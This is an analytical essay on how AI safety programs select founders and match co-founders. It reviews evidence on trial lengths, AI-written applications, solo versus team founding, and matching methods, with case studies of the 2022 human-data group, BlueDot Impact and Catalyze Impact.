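The program considered other criteria besides predicted success. It deliberately chose a mix of applicants, some with doctorates and international contacts and others with years of grassroots work and little formal education. It also wanted founders from many countries, partly to help start regional groups later. These aims are reasonable, but they make the selection harder to evaluate, because the program may have accepted some applicants with weaker scores for other reasons.

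Eight months of work produced eight organizations, which the program presented in *Introducing 8 new evidence-based nonprofits*. That is a good number from 20 people if most of them worked in pairs or small teams. It doesn't show whether the people who did best at interview built the best organizations, but the program could check this if it kept its interview scores.

### An hour, a week or a year

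The table compares three lengths of trial. It assumes that an assessor's time costs $100 an hour, that marking a one-hour task takes 30 minutes, and that a one-week trial pays $2,500 and takes ten hours to supervise and judge. A year of pay and overheads comes to $150,000.

| | One-hour task | One-week paid trial | Paid year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $50 | $3,500 | $150,000 |
| What selectors see | Writing and analysis on a problem they supply | Choice of priorities, response to criticism, work with a possible co-founder | Recruiting, dropping a failing plan, getting others to use the work |
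| What they miss | Persistence, initiative, dealing with people | Behavior after the novelty wears off | How the person runs a larger organization |
| Who is put off | People who are slow under time pressure or writing in a second language | People with full-time jobs or small children | People with senior jobs, mortgages or visas tied to an employer |

A program could run about 43 one-week trials for the price of one paid year. A week is probably the best value for learning how two people work together, but a poor way to learn whether either will persist. A paid year gives much better evidence, and as a test it costs less than its full price, because some of the money would have been spent on developing the organization anyway.

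Deterring candidates is as serious a drawback of trials as their price. The experienced, mid-career people who did well in the data on fast-growing companies probably have demanding jobs and can't be away for a week without explaining why, and paying them doesn't solve this. A program could spread the same 40 hours over evenings and weekends, or judge candidates on work they have already done.

It also makes sense to reserve trials that take a lot of time or money for applicants whom simpler assessments can't separate. When 275 people applied to be MATS mentors for one summer, about 30 advisers reviewed them. Kidd says MATS accepted roughly the top 10 percent and rejected the bottom 40 percent based on those reviews alone. For the rest, it used other evidence, such as returning mentors' ratings from participants they had supervised.

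### Applicants who adapt to the filter

All these estimates depend on applicants behaving much as they did when researchers tested the method. Once people know what a program rewards, they can improve their scores without becoming better founders. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people start aiming at it.

Kidd and Oliver Habryka debated this in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd had written that the field could grow without losing quality because grantmakers and programs could enforce high standards. Habryka replied that they couldn't. He argued that people the field attracts and then rejects feel they deserve its resources, and that some will work to get past its filters or weaken them, making every way of judging talent less reliable. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission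 standards and inflate grades.

Kidd said he had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants. Alongside the rising ratings and test scores, he cited MATS's acceptance rate, which fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025 (about 7 percent of those who completed every stage). Habryka answered that his argument predicted a falling acceptance rate, since it means more people are competing to get in. He suspected that mentors' ratings were rising because more mentors wanted machine learning skill, which the highest-paying employers also want. Kidd said he hadn't meant the acceptance rate as proof on its own.

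Habryka is right about the acceptance rate, which can fall without the participants getting any better. Suppose a program accepts 30 of 90 applicants. If 610 more people apply and none is as good as the original 30, the rate falls from 33 percent to 4.3 percent and the same people get in. The test scores are better evidence, but only of the skill they measure. They also don't prove Habryka's claim that the typical participant has become worse, which he based on his own conversations. He said that half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and Kidd disagreed. MATS could easily settle that point by asking each cohort to write an explanation under supervision and having outsiders grade the answers without knowing the year.

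Adapting to a selection process can be useful. Sackett and colleagues consider it an advantage of work samples and knowledge tests that candidates can improve through study and practice. If applicants expect a program to ask how they have tested their plans, some will interview 20 potential users and improve their plans. But asking for a statement of their commitment to AI safety will teach them to write a better statement. Programs should therefore prefer questions that people can answer well only by doing part of the job, and change the details of any test that people can rehearse.

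### Applications written with AI

Written applications used to be informative about applicants partly because good ones took effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied programmers who applied for short jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job, but it stopped doing so after people adopted language models.

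Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written signals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. A founder program wouldn't lose this much, because it has other evidence. But the workers' visible characteristics, such as their reputation on the site, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so employers couldn't easily have replaced the information in the proposals.

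*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers the same website after it introduced a tool that wrote cover letters. The tool helped weak writers most. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 51 percent, and employers relied more on workers' past reviews. Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in how many jobs employers filled or workers completed. If founder programs react the same way, they will rely more on references and reputation. That would favor people already known in AI safety, although many programs say they want outsiders.

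An experiment by Cowgill and others, which Cui and colleagues describe, is closer to founder selection because it included startup pitches. Investors screened the pitches less accurately when applicants had AI assistance, even though they knew which applicants had used it. Such losses can be fairly small. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research in which applicants' access to ChatGPT reduced screening accuracy by 4 to 9 percent.

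Banning AI doesn't seem to make written applications as informative as they used to be. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyzed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In 2025, most applicants submitted at least one essay that AI had mainly written, although the rules forbade it. The program admitted these applicants less often than comparable applicants who wrote their own essays. In an experiment, admissions officers could often recognize AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-generated.

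Coefficient Giving's filter for AI-generated submissions saves reading time and may remove applicants who made little effort. It could also remove a capable engineer who dislikes writing in English, and Cui and colleagues note that detection tools are unreliable. If a language model scores the applications, applicants could gain an advantage by choosing the right model to write theirs. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found a preference that had nothing to do with the candidate's quality.

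Take-home tasks are vulnerable too, because current models can do most of the writing and analysis they require. A program could let applicants use whatever tools they like, as they would when running an organization, and then question them about the result in a live interview. The interviewer might say that the main funder has withdrawn, or that an AI company has released the same product for free, and ask what the applicant would change. An applicant who understands the plan should be able to rework it on the spot, even if a model wrote the first draft.

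## Experiments and field studies on forming founding teams

A program that selects founders must also decide whether each applicant needs a partner. Many commercial investors think founders do. *Sole Survivors* (Greenberg and Mollick, 2020) reports that the investor Paul Graham ranked having a single founder first on his list of mistakes that kill startups. Techstars, an accelerator, warned solo founders that applying alone would make things more difficult. *Solo vs. Co* (Howell and Bingham, 2019) lists ways a co-founder can help, including writing code, pitching to investors and sharing the emotional strain.

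### Solo founders compared with teams

Greenberg and Mollick found that hardly anyone had tested this belief. They emailed a survey to 65,326 people who had raised money for projects on Kickstarter between 2009 and 2015, and about 12 percent completed it. They analyzed 3,526 ventures whose founders had set up a company, partnership or nonprofit. The table shows how the ventures were doing six months to six years after launch, as implied by the simplest version of their statistical model.

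| Status when surveyed | One founder | Two founders | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running as a business | 66% | 47% | 46% |
| Running as a nonprofit, artistic or other project | 24% | 33% | 36% |
| Not operating | 8% | 18% | 17% |

Solo founders' companies still outlasted those started by teams after Greenberg and Mollick accounted for industry, money raised, experience and the founders' goals. They also earned more revenue than companies started by pairs and about as much as those started by larger teams.

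Founders choose whether to work alone, so Greenberg and Mollick call their results descriptive. Everyone they surveyed had already raised money, so the sample excludes solo founders who tried to raise money and failed. Nearly half of the ventures were in the arts, and on average only about a quarter of a venture's founders worked on it full-time. One person can run a small craft business for years on an income that would not support two.

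The second row of the table matters most for AI safety. Solo founders were less likely to be running a nonprofit, possibly because they had started fewer of them. The survey did not distinguish closed nonprofits from closed businesses, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether a nonprofit with one founder is more likely to close.

### The rise in solo founding

The share of new American startups with one founder rose from 23.7 percent in 2019 to 36.3 percent in the first half of 2025, according to *Solo Founders Report 2025* (Walker and Shad, 2025), which used startup ownership records from Carta. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) gives a figure of 63 percent for companies incorporated through Stripe Atlas, an online service, in part of the second quarter of 2026.

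The two figures differ partly because Stripe counts founders at incorporation and Carta counts them once fundraising starts, according to *Solo founder raises 50M from Kleiner Perkins and Founders Fund* (2026) in Solo Founders, the newsletter of a program that promotes founding alone. Some people who incorporate alone may find a partner or give up before they raise money. Investors still give more to teams. Solo founders led 30 percent of startups founded in 2024 but received only 14.7 percent of the money raised in priced share sales that year.

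AI is probably one cause of the increase. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) describes an analysis by Nasdaq economists, which found that US business applications for one-person firms had risen more than 20 percent since early 2025, while those for firms likely to hire had hardly changed. The economists link this to AI coding agents, but some of the rise came from tax changes that pushed people selling on Etsy and eBay to register as businesses.

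*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that AI itself made a difference. It uses registrations of more than 12 million Chinese firms to compare small areas within the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms grew faster in areas where inventors had filed AI patents before 2020. Founding teams there became smaller, and a larger share of founders were starting their first firm.

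Starting alone has become easier, but teams still have an advantage among the top-ranked products. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and vote on it. By 2025, launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams. But the share of teams among each day's top ten products rose from 50 to 53 percent after ChatGPT appeared. The gains went mainly to teams of more than three, while pairs and solo founders lost ground. Votes are an imperfect measure because larger teams can ask more friends to vote. The data end in July 2025, so they miss the latest coding agents.

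More recent revenue figures from Stripe show a similar pattern. Carey found that solo-founded startups earned more than others early on, but after two years the top tenth of startups with several founders had 53 percent more revenue than the top tenth of solo startups. Among the very best companies that had taken no outside investment, the gap was only 5 percent.

These findings are compatible with Greenberg and Mollick's if solo founders are better at surviving and teams are better at growing large. An AI safety funder would then need to decide whether it wants survival or growth. One person might run a training course or maintain a set of tests for years. An organization that Coefficient Giving hopes will grow to $10 million has more use for a second founder, because AI tools can draft its budget and write its code but can't replace a colleague who tells a researcher that the project isn't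 working.

### An experiment on choosing teammates and ideas

In all these studies, founders chose their own partners, so good teams may have succeeded because good founders attract one another. *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that avoided this problem, with 939 students in a compulsory business course at a German university. The students worked on a pitch for a new company for 11 weeks, mostly in teams of three.

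Boss and colleagues randomly assigned students to choose their teammates, their idea, both or neither. Students who could choose teammates had about 30 minutes to do it in a hallway, where a bell rang every two minutes to make them talk to someone new. Students who could not choose an idea received one of 15 that the researchers had prepared.

Forty entrepreneurs and investors then judged the pitches without seeing the students' names. Three judges rated each pitch on its novelty, feasibility, market potential and chance of success, and on whether they would invite the team to a meeting. They also divided a fictional $1 million among the pitches they had read. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's combined score was above that of the students who chose neither.

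| | Researchers assigned the idea | Students chose the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned the team | 0 | 0.40 |
| Students chose the team | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Students did best when they chose the idea but not their teammates. Judges gave their pitches an average of about $31,000 of the fictional money, compared with $14,000 for students who chose neither and $20,000 for those who chose both. The score of 0.10 for choosing both is too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.20 for choosing only the team is also uncertain, because it was only 0.05 before Boss and colleagues adjusted for differences between mentors, judges and cohorts.

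Other raters compared short descriptions of 15 assigned and 15 chosen ideas and found no significant difference in quality. A better fit between the idea and the team's interests explained some of the gain, and motivation may explain more.

Boss and colleagues suspect that students who chose both became overconfident. They rated their project's chance of success about 14 percentage points higher than students who chose neither did, while the judges saw little difference between the two groups. Self-chosen teams were also more alike in gender and field of study, but this did not explain their weaker pitches.

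A course pitch is weak evidence of how well a team would run a lasting organization. The students had no salaries at stake, and the course kept their teams together. Boss and colleagues themselves call pitches a noisy predictor of business success. Among the Nigerian winners, the correlation between plan scores and employment was about 0.14. If pitches predicted outcomes only that well, a pitch that was 0.40 standard deviations better would predict an outcome only about 0.06 standard deviations better.

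Students who were assigned both a problem and partners did worst, so the experiment is still a warning to programs that supply both. It doesn't support assigning permanent co-founders at random. Three students can tolerate an arbitrary team for 11 weeks, but few people would leave a good job to spend years with a partner someone else picked. A program could more easily assign partners for a short first project, let them choose the idea, and let them decide afterward whether to continue.

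### Friends, former colleagues and strangers

According to SmartCompany, Noam Wasserman, then a professor at Harvard Business School, found that teams of friends and relatives were the most common kind and the least stable. In *Founder strife blamed for startup failures*, Martin Gonzalez, who created a Google research program on founders, says that partnerships between former co-workers or acquaintances last longer.

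Former colleagues have seen each other miss deadlines and handle criticism, while friends may know each other well without ever having disagreed about money. Research on hiring fits this explanation. Strategic Management Society's *When and when not to hire personal connections for your startup* describes a study in which young firms did better if they hired people the founders had recently worked with. Firms that hired the founders' elementary school classmates did worse than firms that didn't. These findings may not fully apply to co-founders, who are harder to replace than employees.

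In the German experiment, students seemed to benefit a little from having teammates they already knew. About 18 percent of the benefit of choosing a team came from working with people they had named in advance as preferred partners. This is consistent with Wasserman, because friends may cooperate smoothly for 11 weeks and still fall out in the third year.

Existing friendships can also reduce what founders gain from a shared program. Hasan and Koning (2019) ran an experiment at a startup bootcamp in India, reported in *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance*. The organizers randomly assigned 112 participants to teams of three for each of the first two weeks and arranged 13 shorter random meetings. In the third week, participants formed their own teams.

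Hasan and Koning measured the quality of the teams' product prototypes. Among teams whose members had no earlier ties to others at the bootcamp, those working near teams that were one standard deviation better produced prototypes about two-thirds of a standard deviation better. Teams whose members already knew many participants talked less with their neighbors, and the quality of nearby teams did not affect their prototypes. A prototype is more concrete than a pitch, but it still represents days of work rather than years.

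AI safety is a small field, so a residency in Berkeley will probably bring together many people who know each other. Its organizers could get more out of the shared office by seating newcomers beside the strongest teams.

The bootcamp also gives a rough idea of how often introductions lead to advice relationships. At the end of the third week, participants said they went to about 26 percent of their first-week teammates for advice, compared with about 9 percent of people they had met only in a short feedback session that week and 5 percent of people with whom the organizers had never paired them. Four days of joint work therefore led to advice relationships much more often than a short conversation did, but most teammates still did not become advisers, let alone co-founders.

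### Similar and complementary skills

The evidence on mixing skills is less clear than the usual advice to find a cofounder different from yourself suggests. Boss and colleagues describe two experiments by Hoogendoorn and others, who assigned students to teams that started real ventures as part of their studies. In the first, teams with a more even mix of men and women did better than teams dominated by men. In the second, which varied members' cognitive ability, average ability made no difference, but teams with a moderate spread of ability did better than teams with a very small or very large spread.

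A moderate spread may work best because teammates need enough in common to follow each other's reasoning. That would also fit the conflict among opposite specialists in the experiment with Dutch schoolchildren. A researcher and an operator who found an AI safety organization will have different skills by design. They probably also need to agree on which risks matter most, because they can't use sales figures to settle that kind of dispute.

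None of these experiments tested teams of a researcher and an operator, the combination most relevant to AI safety. A program could test this with little extra work by assigning some participants a trial partner with similar skills and others a partner with different skills, then recording which pairs chose to continue.

### The claim that 65 percent of startups fail because founders fall out

People who urge founders to choose partners slowly often cite the claim that 65% of startups fail because of co-founder conflict. eChai's *Harvard Business School Professor Says 65% of Startups Fail for One Reason* attributes this claim to Wasserman's research on more than 10,000 founders.

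According to GoingVC's *Surviving the Startup Gauntlet*, 65 percent of leading venture capitalists named bad senior management as the main reason that high-potential startups failed. The figure comes from a survey that Gorman and Sahlman published in 1989. Wasserman cited the survey in his book *The Founder's Dilemmas*, but it is separate from his own, much later data on thousands of startups.

As people repeated the figure, they described its cause more narrowly. OnStartups' *Avoiding Founder Failure*, a list of tips for founders, gives the cause as "problems within the management team", which is close to the survey. *Noam Wasserman's 5 lessons to avoid common founding pitfalls* (Gruber, 2014), a report on a talk by Wasserman, uses "people problems". By the time the figure reached eChai, the cause had become fights between co-founders.

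Bad management includes problems other than fights between founders, such as a solo founder hiring the wrong people. The survey also recorded the opinions of investors, who may prefer blaming a company's managers to admitting that they picked a bad market. Finally, it covered only failed companies. Founders of successful companies may quarrel just as often, in which case quarrels would not explain why the others failed.

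Conflict between founders may well be a common cause of failure, but this number is not evidence of how common it is, or of whether it is better to found with a partner or alone. A program that wants a useful figure could record how many of its own pairs separate within two years and whether their organizations continue.

### Two commercial ways of matching founders

Y Combinator runs a free website for people who want a co-founder. Users post a profile with their skills, location and interests, describe the partner they want, and browse other profiles. If one user sends an invitation and the other accepts, the site puts them in touch. Y Combinator encourages them to try a project together before they commit, but leaves them to decide whether to do it and when to stop.

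Entrepreneur First, which began in London in 2011, selects individuals who usually have no company yet and brings them together in person as a cohort. Participants pair up and start work on an idea almost at once. Staff watch the pairs and encourage people to leave a partnership that isn't working and try another. The teams that remain pitch to Entrepreneur First for investment.

The website can offer far more potential partners, while the cohort lets people learn what working together is like. Entrepreneur First also screens everyone before they meet, so people can be more confident in a stranger's ability. However, participants have to give up other work for weeks.

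Y Combinator publicizes its number of matches, and Entrepreneur First publicizes the number and total value of its companies. Both also publicize success stories. The totals don't show how often a match works. If a site reported 10,000 matches and 50 of them led to companies that raised money, its success rate would be half a percent, and some of those founders would have found a partner anyway. A better measure would be the share of pairs still working together after a year, compared with the results of similar people who looked for a partner without the program's help.

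### Why an algorithm can't do most of the matching

Suppose a program pairs equal numbers of researchers and operators, and each person ranks everyone in the other group. Economists call a matching stable if no researcher and operator would both prefer each other to their current partners.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists in this case, and showed how to find one. Each researcher makes an offer to their first choice. Each operator provisionally keeps the best offer and rejects the rest. Rejected researchers then make an offer to their next choice, and operators may drop an earlier offer for a better one. When nobody has any more offers to make, the matching is stable.

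Founders don't always divide into two groups, since two researchers may want to work together. If anyone can pair with anyone, there may be no stable matching. Suppose Ana prefers Ben to Carl, Ben prefers Carl to Ana, and Carl prefers Ana to Ben, and all three would take either partner over working alone. Whichever two pair up, one of them would rather be with the person left out, who would accept.

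A larger problem is that people who have just met can't accurately produce the rankings the method needs. Suppose the quality of a partnership follows a bell curve, a profile predicts it with a validity of 0.2, and a week of joint work predicts it with a validity of 0.6. Someone who picks the best of 100 profiles can expect a partnership 0.5 standard deviations better than average. Working for a week with each of three random people and keeping the best partner gives the same expected result. Choosing those three people by their profiles instead of at random raises the figure to about 0.9.

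This example assumes that every chosen partner says yes, and the two validities are guesses. But it suggests that a program should use profiles to draw up a short list and spend most of its effort on trials. The program could ask participants for new rankings after each round and let them leave unmatched if nobody suits them.

Even accurate rankings would show only whom people want to work with. In the German experiment, students who chose both their teammates and their idea were the most confident, but their pitches were no better than those of students who chose neither. Staff could therefore ask each pair to show what they produced together, as well as asking whether they enjoyed working together.

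Founders' preferences also keep changing after they are matched. A researcher who was happy with an operator at the start may want a different partner once the organization has 15 employees. Company founders often earn their shares over several years, which partly settles what happens if one leaves early. A nonprofit has no shares, so its founders would need to agree at the start who would stay if they separated.

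## Reports from co-founder matching in AI safety

AI safety organizers have tried several ways to bring co-founders together, and some have described what happened. The fullest account is about six people who tried in 2022 to find founders among themselves for someone else's idea.

### Six people and one idea

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, wanted someone to start a company that would supply better human data for alignment research. Researchers often need people to write examples or compare a model's answers, and the work can be too subtle for ordinary data-labeling workers. Barnes and Marc-Everin Carauleanu had both won prizes for suggestions of this kind in a project ideas competition at the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. Barnes talked to interested people at a London conference in April 2022, then sent them a five-page description and left them to organize themselves.

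Patrick Gruban, one of the group, set up a form to gauge interest and asked Charity Entrepreneurship for help. The incubator, now called Ambitious Impact, had a well-developed method for matching founders. Participants in its program worked in pairs for five weeks, on two charity-related projects a day. Each week they submitted their preferences among partners and ideas, which influenced whom they worked with next. The staff then recommended teams, and each team spent the last three weeks on a funding proposal. At five working days a week, each participant would do about 50 short projects, enough to work with everyone else in a cohort of 20 and return to the best partners several times.

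Charity Entrepreneurship had no staff to spare, but it gave the group advice and documents and later lent them its London office. Six people went ahead on their own. The process took seven weeks, mainly because many of them weren't free until mid-June.

They started with *50 Questions to Explore with a Potential Co-Founder* and edited the list. Everyone wrote and shared their answers, then called each of the other five to discuss compatibility and possible roles, and no pair ruled out working together.

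For the next five weeks, everyone worked online with a different partner each week for 45 minutes, so each of the 15 possible pairs had one session. Nobody had prepared any tasks, so in the first and third weeks each pair invented one for another pair to do the following week. In the fifth week, the pairs planned the agenda for the meeting in London. As a result, only six of the 15 pairs did a task together, while six others wrote one. Rudolf Laine and Mathieu Putz, who were eventually chosen, had spent their session writing a task.

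The group had hoped to work together in London for several days, but other commitments cut this to a weekend, and a delayed flight kept one person away until the middle of the second day. In the first session, two people said they weren't currently considering becoming founders but would be happy to advise. One participant wanted to persuade the others to consider a related but different startup.

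That evening, the participants wrote down who they would most like as a co-founder. The next morning, they pasted their answers into a shared document at the same moment, so nobody could adjust their answer to suit someone else's. They then had more one-to-one conversations and agreed not to leave without choosing a pair. At the second reveal that afternoon, three people still wanted to be founders, and two of them named the same person. He talked to both again and chose one, mainly because they already knew each other and had worked together.

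Before the weekend, two participants with no history together had shared only one call and one 45-minute session. People learn much more about someone by working with them, so strangers were at a disadvantage to past collaborators, even when they would have made equally good partners.

The process did show the group who was serious. One participant named "Knowing who's interested" as its most helpful result. But asking everyone directly in the first week could have revealed much of this. Only three of the six wanted to be founders by the end, so 12 of the 15 pairs that worked together included someone who didn't want to be one. Some of the other three may have lost interest because of what they learned during the process, which would have been useful to them but not to the rest of the group.

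### What the six would have changed

Afterward, all six rated the result 4 out of 5. They were less happy with the process and clearly preferred the in-person parts.

| Step | Average usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| First group call | 3.8 |
| Written answers to the 50 questions | 2.3 |
| One-to-one calls about the answers | 3.0 |
| Five weeks of 45-minute sessions | 3.2 |
| One-to-one conversations in London | 4.3 |
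| Narrowing down the founders after the final reveal | 4.4 |

With six respondents, one person's opinion can move an average by more than half a point. The conversations in London may have gone well partly because everyone had already read the others' answers and talked to them, so a group that skipped those steps might find its first meeting less useful.

The participants had different ideas about what went wrong. Siméon Campos thought the big mistake was to look for founders before interviewing potential customers, which left most of the group with only a vague idea of the business. He would have commissioned someone to do the interviews first. Maris Sala thought the group had tested fit the wrong way. Since the choice in the end depended on who had worked together, Sala would have replaced the questions and test sessions with specific projects lasting a few weeks.

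Another participant would have preferred no formal process, with people contacting each other and starting to work. Gruban noted that several teams might then have approached the same alignment researchers for interviews, although they could have coordinated to avoid this.

Campos's and Sala's proposals fit together well. Laine and Putz later interviewed about 15 researchers, and the group had 15 pairs. If each pair had used its session to interview one researcher, the group would have had a fair idea before London of whether anyone wanted the product, and everyone would have seen the others do part of the job. Interviews also suit two people, since one can talk while the other takes notes and adds questions, as Laine and Putz did.

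### What happened to the pair and the idea

In *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org* (2022), the chosen pair, Laine (who publishes as L Rudolf L) and Putz, explain why they stopped. They asked researchers about their biggest problems before mentioning data, and focused on what people had already spent time or money on, because people can easily praise an idea they would never pay for.

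Gathering data took researchers a lot of effort. One person estimated that it made up about 60 percent of an OpenAI team's work. But much of the difficulty came from dealing with people, which was messy, and researchers who had used Surge AI, an existing supplier, were mostly satisfied. The pair found three possible first projects, including one with Ought, a research group that spent about 15 hours a week collecting data and would have been glad to hand this over, but no lab described an urgent need. The pair foresaw a team of only about ten people after five years, even if things went much better than expected.

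They said they gave up after about a month, while Gruban said it was a month and a half. Barnes praised the write-up, and the Future Fund removed the project from its list of ideas. The write-up probably saved other people from repeating the work.

It is less clear that earlier interviews would have saved the group seven weeks, as Campos's diagnosis implies. Sam Bowman, whose lab used such data, commented that the idea had looked extremely promising given what was publicly knowable that spring. Ethan Perez, another researcher, said he had changed his mind over the previous few months, while working with Surge. Interviews in April might therefore have been more encouraging, and the founders would have discovered the problem later.

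Putz and Laine's match ended when they dropped the idea. Putz planned to run a machine learning engineering bootcamp, and Laine went on to finish a master's degree. The case therefore can't show how well they would have run an organization together.

The group had tested whether people would enjoy working together, but paid less attention to the skills the pair would need if their first plan failed. The pair also considered a nonprofit that would study how to make human feedback more accurate, but decided against it partly because neither had research experience beyond an undergraduate project.

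### BlueDot's change from individuals to pairs

In 2025, BlueDot Impact invited seven people to London for a five-day course on strategy for artificial general intelligence. On the first day, BlueDot realized it would be running something closer to an incubator, and the course became its first incubator week. BlueDot aimed to find at least one pair of co-founders, but when it set that goal, staff could already see that no two of the seven would start something together.

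The organizers thought the participants were sharp and blamed their own failure to select people who might suit each other. Mixing technical people, policy specialists and generalists had also made it harder to work on any plan in depth. For future weeks they planned interviews, writing samples and separate tracks for policy, research and commercial ventures. They also wanted to attract more pairs.

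The week still led BlueDot to give £50,000 to Exona, a startup that prices the risks of AI models. Within about a month, Exona had raised more money and was hiring. If the staff were right about the seven, Exona did not come from a match made that week. A program can therefore miss its matching goal and still find a founder worth funding.

By November 2026, BlueDot Impact had largely stopped trying to match strangers during its weeklong program. Applicants to the program, now in San Francisco, bring a friend, colleague or existing co-founder, and the two work on a real problem for five days. If they suit each other, they can pitch for a grant of up to $200,000, with money available within two weeks. BlueDot occasionally admits an outstanding solo applicant, who works only on threats, interventions and a pitch. It tells people without a partner that they have probably already met the right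 one, and suggests they consider past collaborators. It also offers a database of potential co-founders.

The new format makes good use of what people already know about each other. It also lets them raise the subject comfortably, since asking a colleague to try a week together is a much smaller request than asking them to found an organization. This is consistent with the German experiment, in which students benefited slightly from teammates they already knew.

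The drawback is that the program now relies on applicants' existing contacts. A security engineer at a bank may have worked with many excellent people but none who would leave their job to work on AI risk. A program for pairs gives the least help to people like this, who may need introductions more than anyone else.

BlueDot reports that its past cohorts had 50 participants and raised more than $10 million in external funding. It doesn't report how many organizations they started, how many pairs took part or how many are still together. The average of more than $200,000 per participant is a poor guide to what a typical founder raised, because one company might have raised most of the money. The total also combines the first cohort of individuals with later cohorts that the program selected differently.

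Because BlueDot changed its approach, a breakdown of the total would let readers compare the share of individuals who founded something with the share of pairs who did. The comparison would be rough, since the screening, location and grant size also changed, but it would be much more informative about matching than the total is.

### Catalyze Impact's pilot

Catalyze Impact has made the most sustained attempt to match co-founders who don't know each other. It wanted to run a program like Charity Entrepreneurship's, but for AI safety research organizations, and it had sought its own co-founders through an open call.

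In its pilot proposal, Catalyze Impact planned to take up to 20 people, including at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs. Everyone had to be ambitiously altruistic, share the program's values and be easy to work with. Researchers also needed a good technical record, a strong understanding of AI safety, an aptitude for managing research and a promising proposal for an organization. Catalyze planned to have outside experts judge the proposals, and it also wanted each proposal to have a clear path to impact and the potential to grow. Entrepreneurs needed about two years of project management experience and strong problem-solving ability, and ideally had founded something before.

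This admissions policy addresses Lazear's problem of uneven skills. The program admitted both kinds of specialist, hoping to create pairs with no serious weakness. When Catalyze later advertised for applicants, it added a third profile, an "all-rounder" with a mix of both sets of skills.

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave Catalyze's project a small grant and became an unpaid adviser. He had seen many MATS participants who wanted to start organizations but had no entrepreneurial experience and knew few suitable partners. But he worried that there might not be enough senior research talent to create many viable organizations right away. He was also concerned that two of the three team members had little experience building an organization. He recommended a small trial before a large program. Catalyze had budgeted $635,000 but had raised about $130,000 by mid-2024, so it ran an adjusted version of its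 program.

Catalyze Impact's program started online in late 2024. Participants tested their fit mainly by doing projects together, which also developed their research proposals. Toward the end of this phase, each pair was to decide whether to commit to the next phase, and Catalyze would decide whether the pair was ready. Pairs that continued would work together in London in January, with advisers and introductions to funders, while they kept testing the partnership.

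This puts the main decision after some joint work but before the expensive part of the program. It also gives each pair a natural point to separate before either person has left a job or set up a company because of the other.

### How many of Catalyze's matches lasted

Catalyze Impact received over 200 applications for the pilot and credits it with producing 11 organizations. It has not published how many pairs formed during the program or how many still exist, but other accounts include some of this information.

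When Catalyze Impact introduced the 11 organizations, seven listed one founder, three listed two and one listed three. Participants were supposed to arrive in London with a co-founder, so either the program let many continue alone or many partnerships ended before the organizations were introduced. The founders of the other four organizations may not all have met through the program, since some of the 11 had begun before it started. For example, a founder of TamperSec, which makes hardware security for AI chips, had been working on it full-time since September 2024.

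Wiser Human is the most likely example of a lasting match. According to its *Expression of Interest*, Francesca Gomez and Sebastien Ben M'Barek founded it at the incubator in January 2025. It received only $15,000 from Catalyze's network of funders at first, but it later completed a 60,000-test study of safeguards for AI agents and planned more work of the same kind.

The best record of a failed match is a postmortem that Ronak Mehta, founder of Coordinal Research, published in May 2026. Mehta joined Catalyze after finishing MATS and began working with another participant, but they separated in late January 2025. Mehta then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau. Catalyze's introduction had listed each of them as the sole founder of a separate organization, both aiming to automate safety research.

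They secured $125,000 from investors, set up a company that they owned equally, and split in October 2025. Mehta worked with a third partner from November until late January 2026. Mehta later wound the project down after Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing insufficient research experience.

The timing of each split affected what the founders had to settle. The first pair had no company to divide when they separated. The second had to unwind equal ownership of a company, and the third had to agree on intellectual property and fair pay. A program helps an unsuitable pair by helping them separate early, and counting every separation as a failure would give its staff a reason to keep unsuitable pairs together.

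Mehta thinks both later splits were right and should have happened sooner, and that going solo from the start might have been better. In Mehta's view, the advice to find a co-founder is partly a way for funders to protect themselves, while founders spend a lot of time with partners who won't work out. One person's experience doesn't show that working alone would have gone better. Mehta also describes trying to be an organizer, a research engineer and a cloud engineer at once, and building things without showing them to anyone, problems a good partner can help with.

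Catalyze aimed for at least three in five participants to find a co-founder through the program and still be working with them four months after it ended. Its closing report doesn't include this figure. Mehta and Thibodeau would have counted as a success under this measure in June 2025, but they split four months later. Checking after a year or two would be more useful.

Catalyze most often cites participants' estimates that the program put them about 11 months ahead on average. This figure is hard to interpret. Nobody knows how quickly they would have progressed without the program, and grateful participants may guess generously. A few large estimates can also raise the average. If eight of ten founders said they saved three months and the other two said 43, the average would be 11. The measure also doesn't work for someone who would never have founded anything without the program.

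Mehta gave Catalyze one of its strongest testimonials, crediting co-founder matching among other things and saying that Coordinal could not have existed without the program. That may well be true, in which case the program led to an organization that closed after about 15 months. Whether that was good depends on what Mehta would have done instead.

Catalyze planned to run several programs a year from 2026. By March 2026, however, its website described highly customized one-to-one support, including introductions to potential co-founders. This version of the page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, gives a total of about 15 organizations, most of which had raised six- or seven-figure sums. The total is about four higher than in the pilot. Catalyze has not published separate results for a 2026 cohort.

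### Evenings for meeting co-founders

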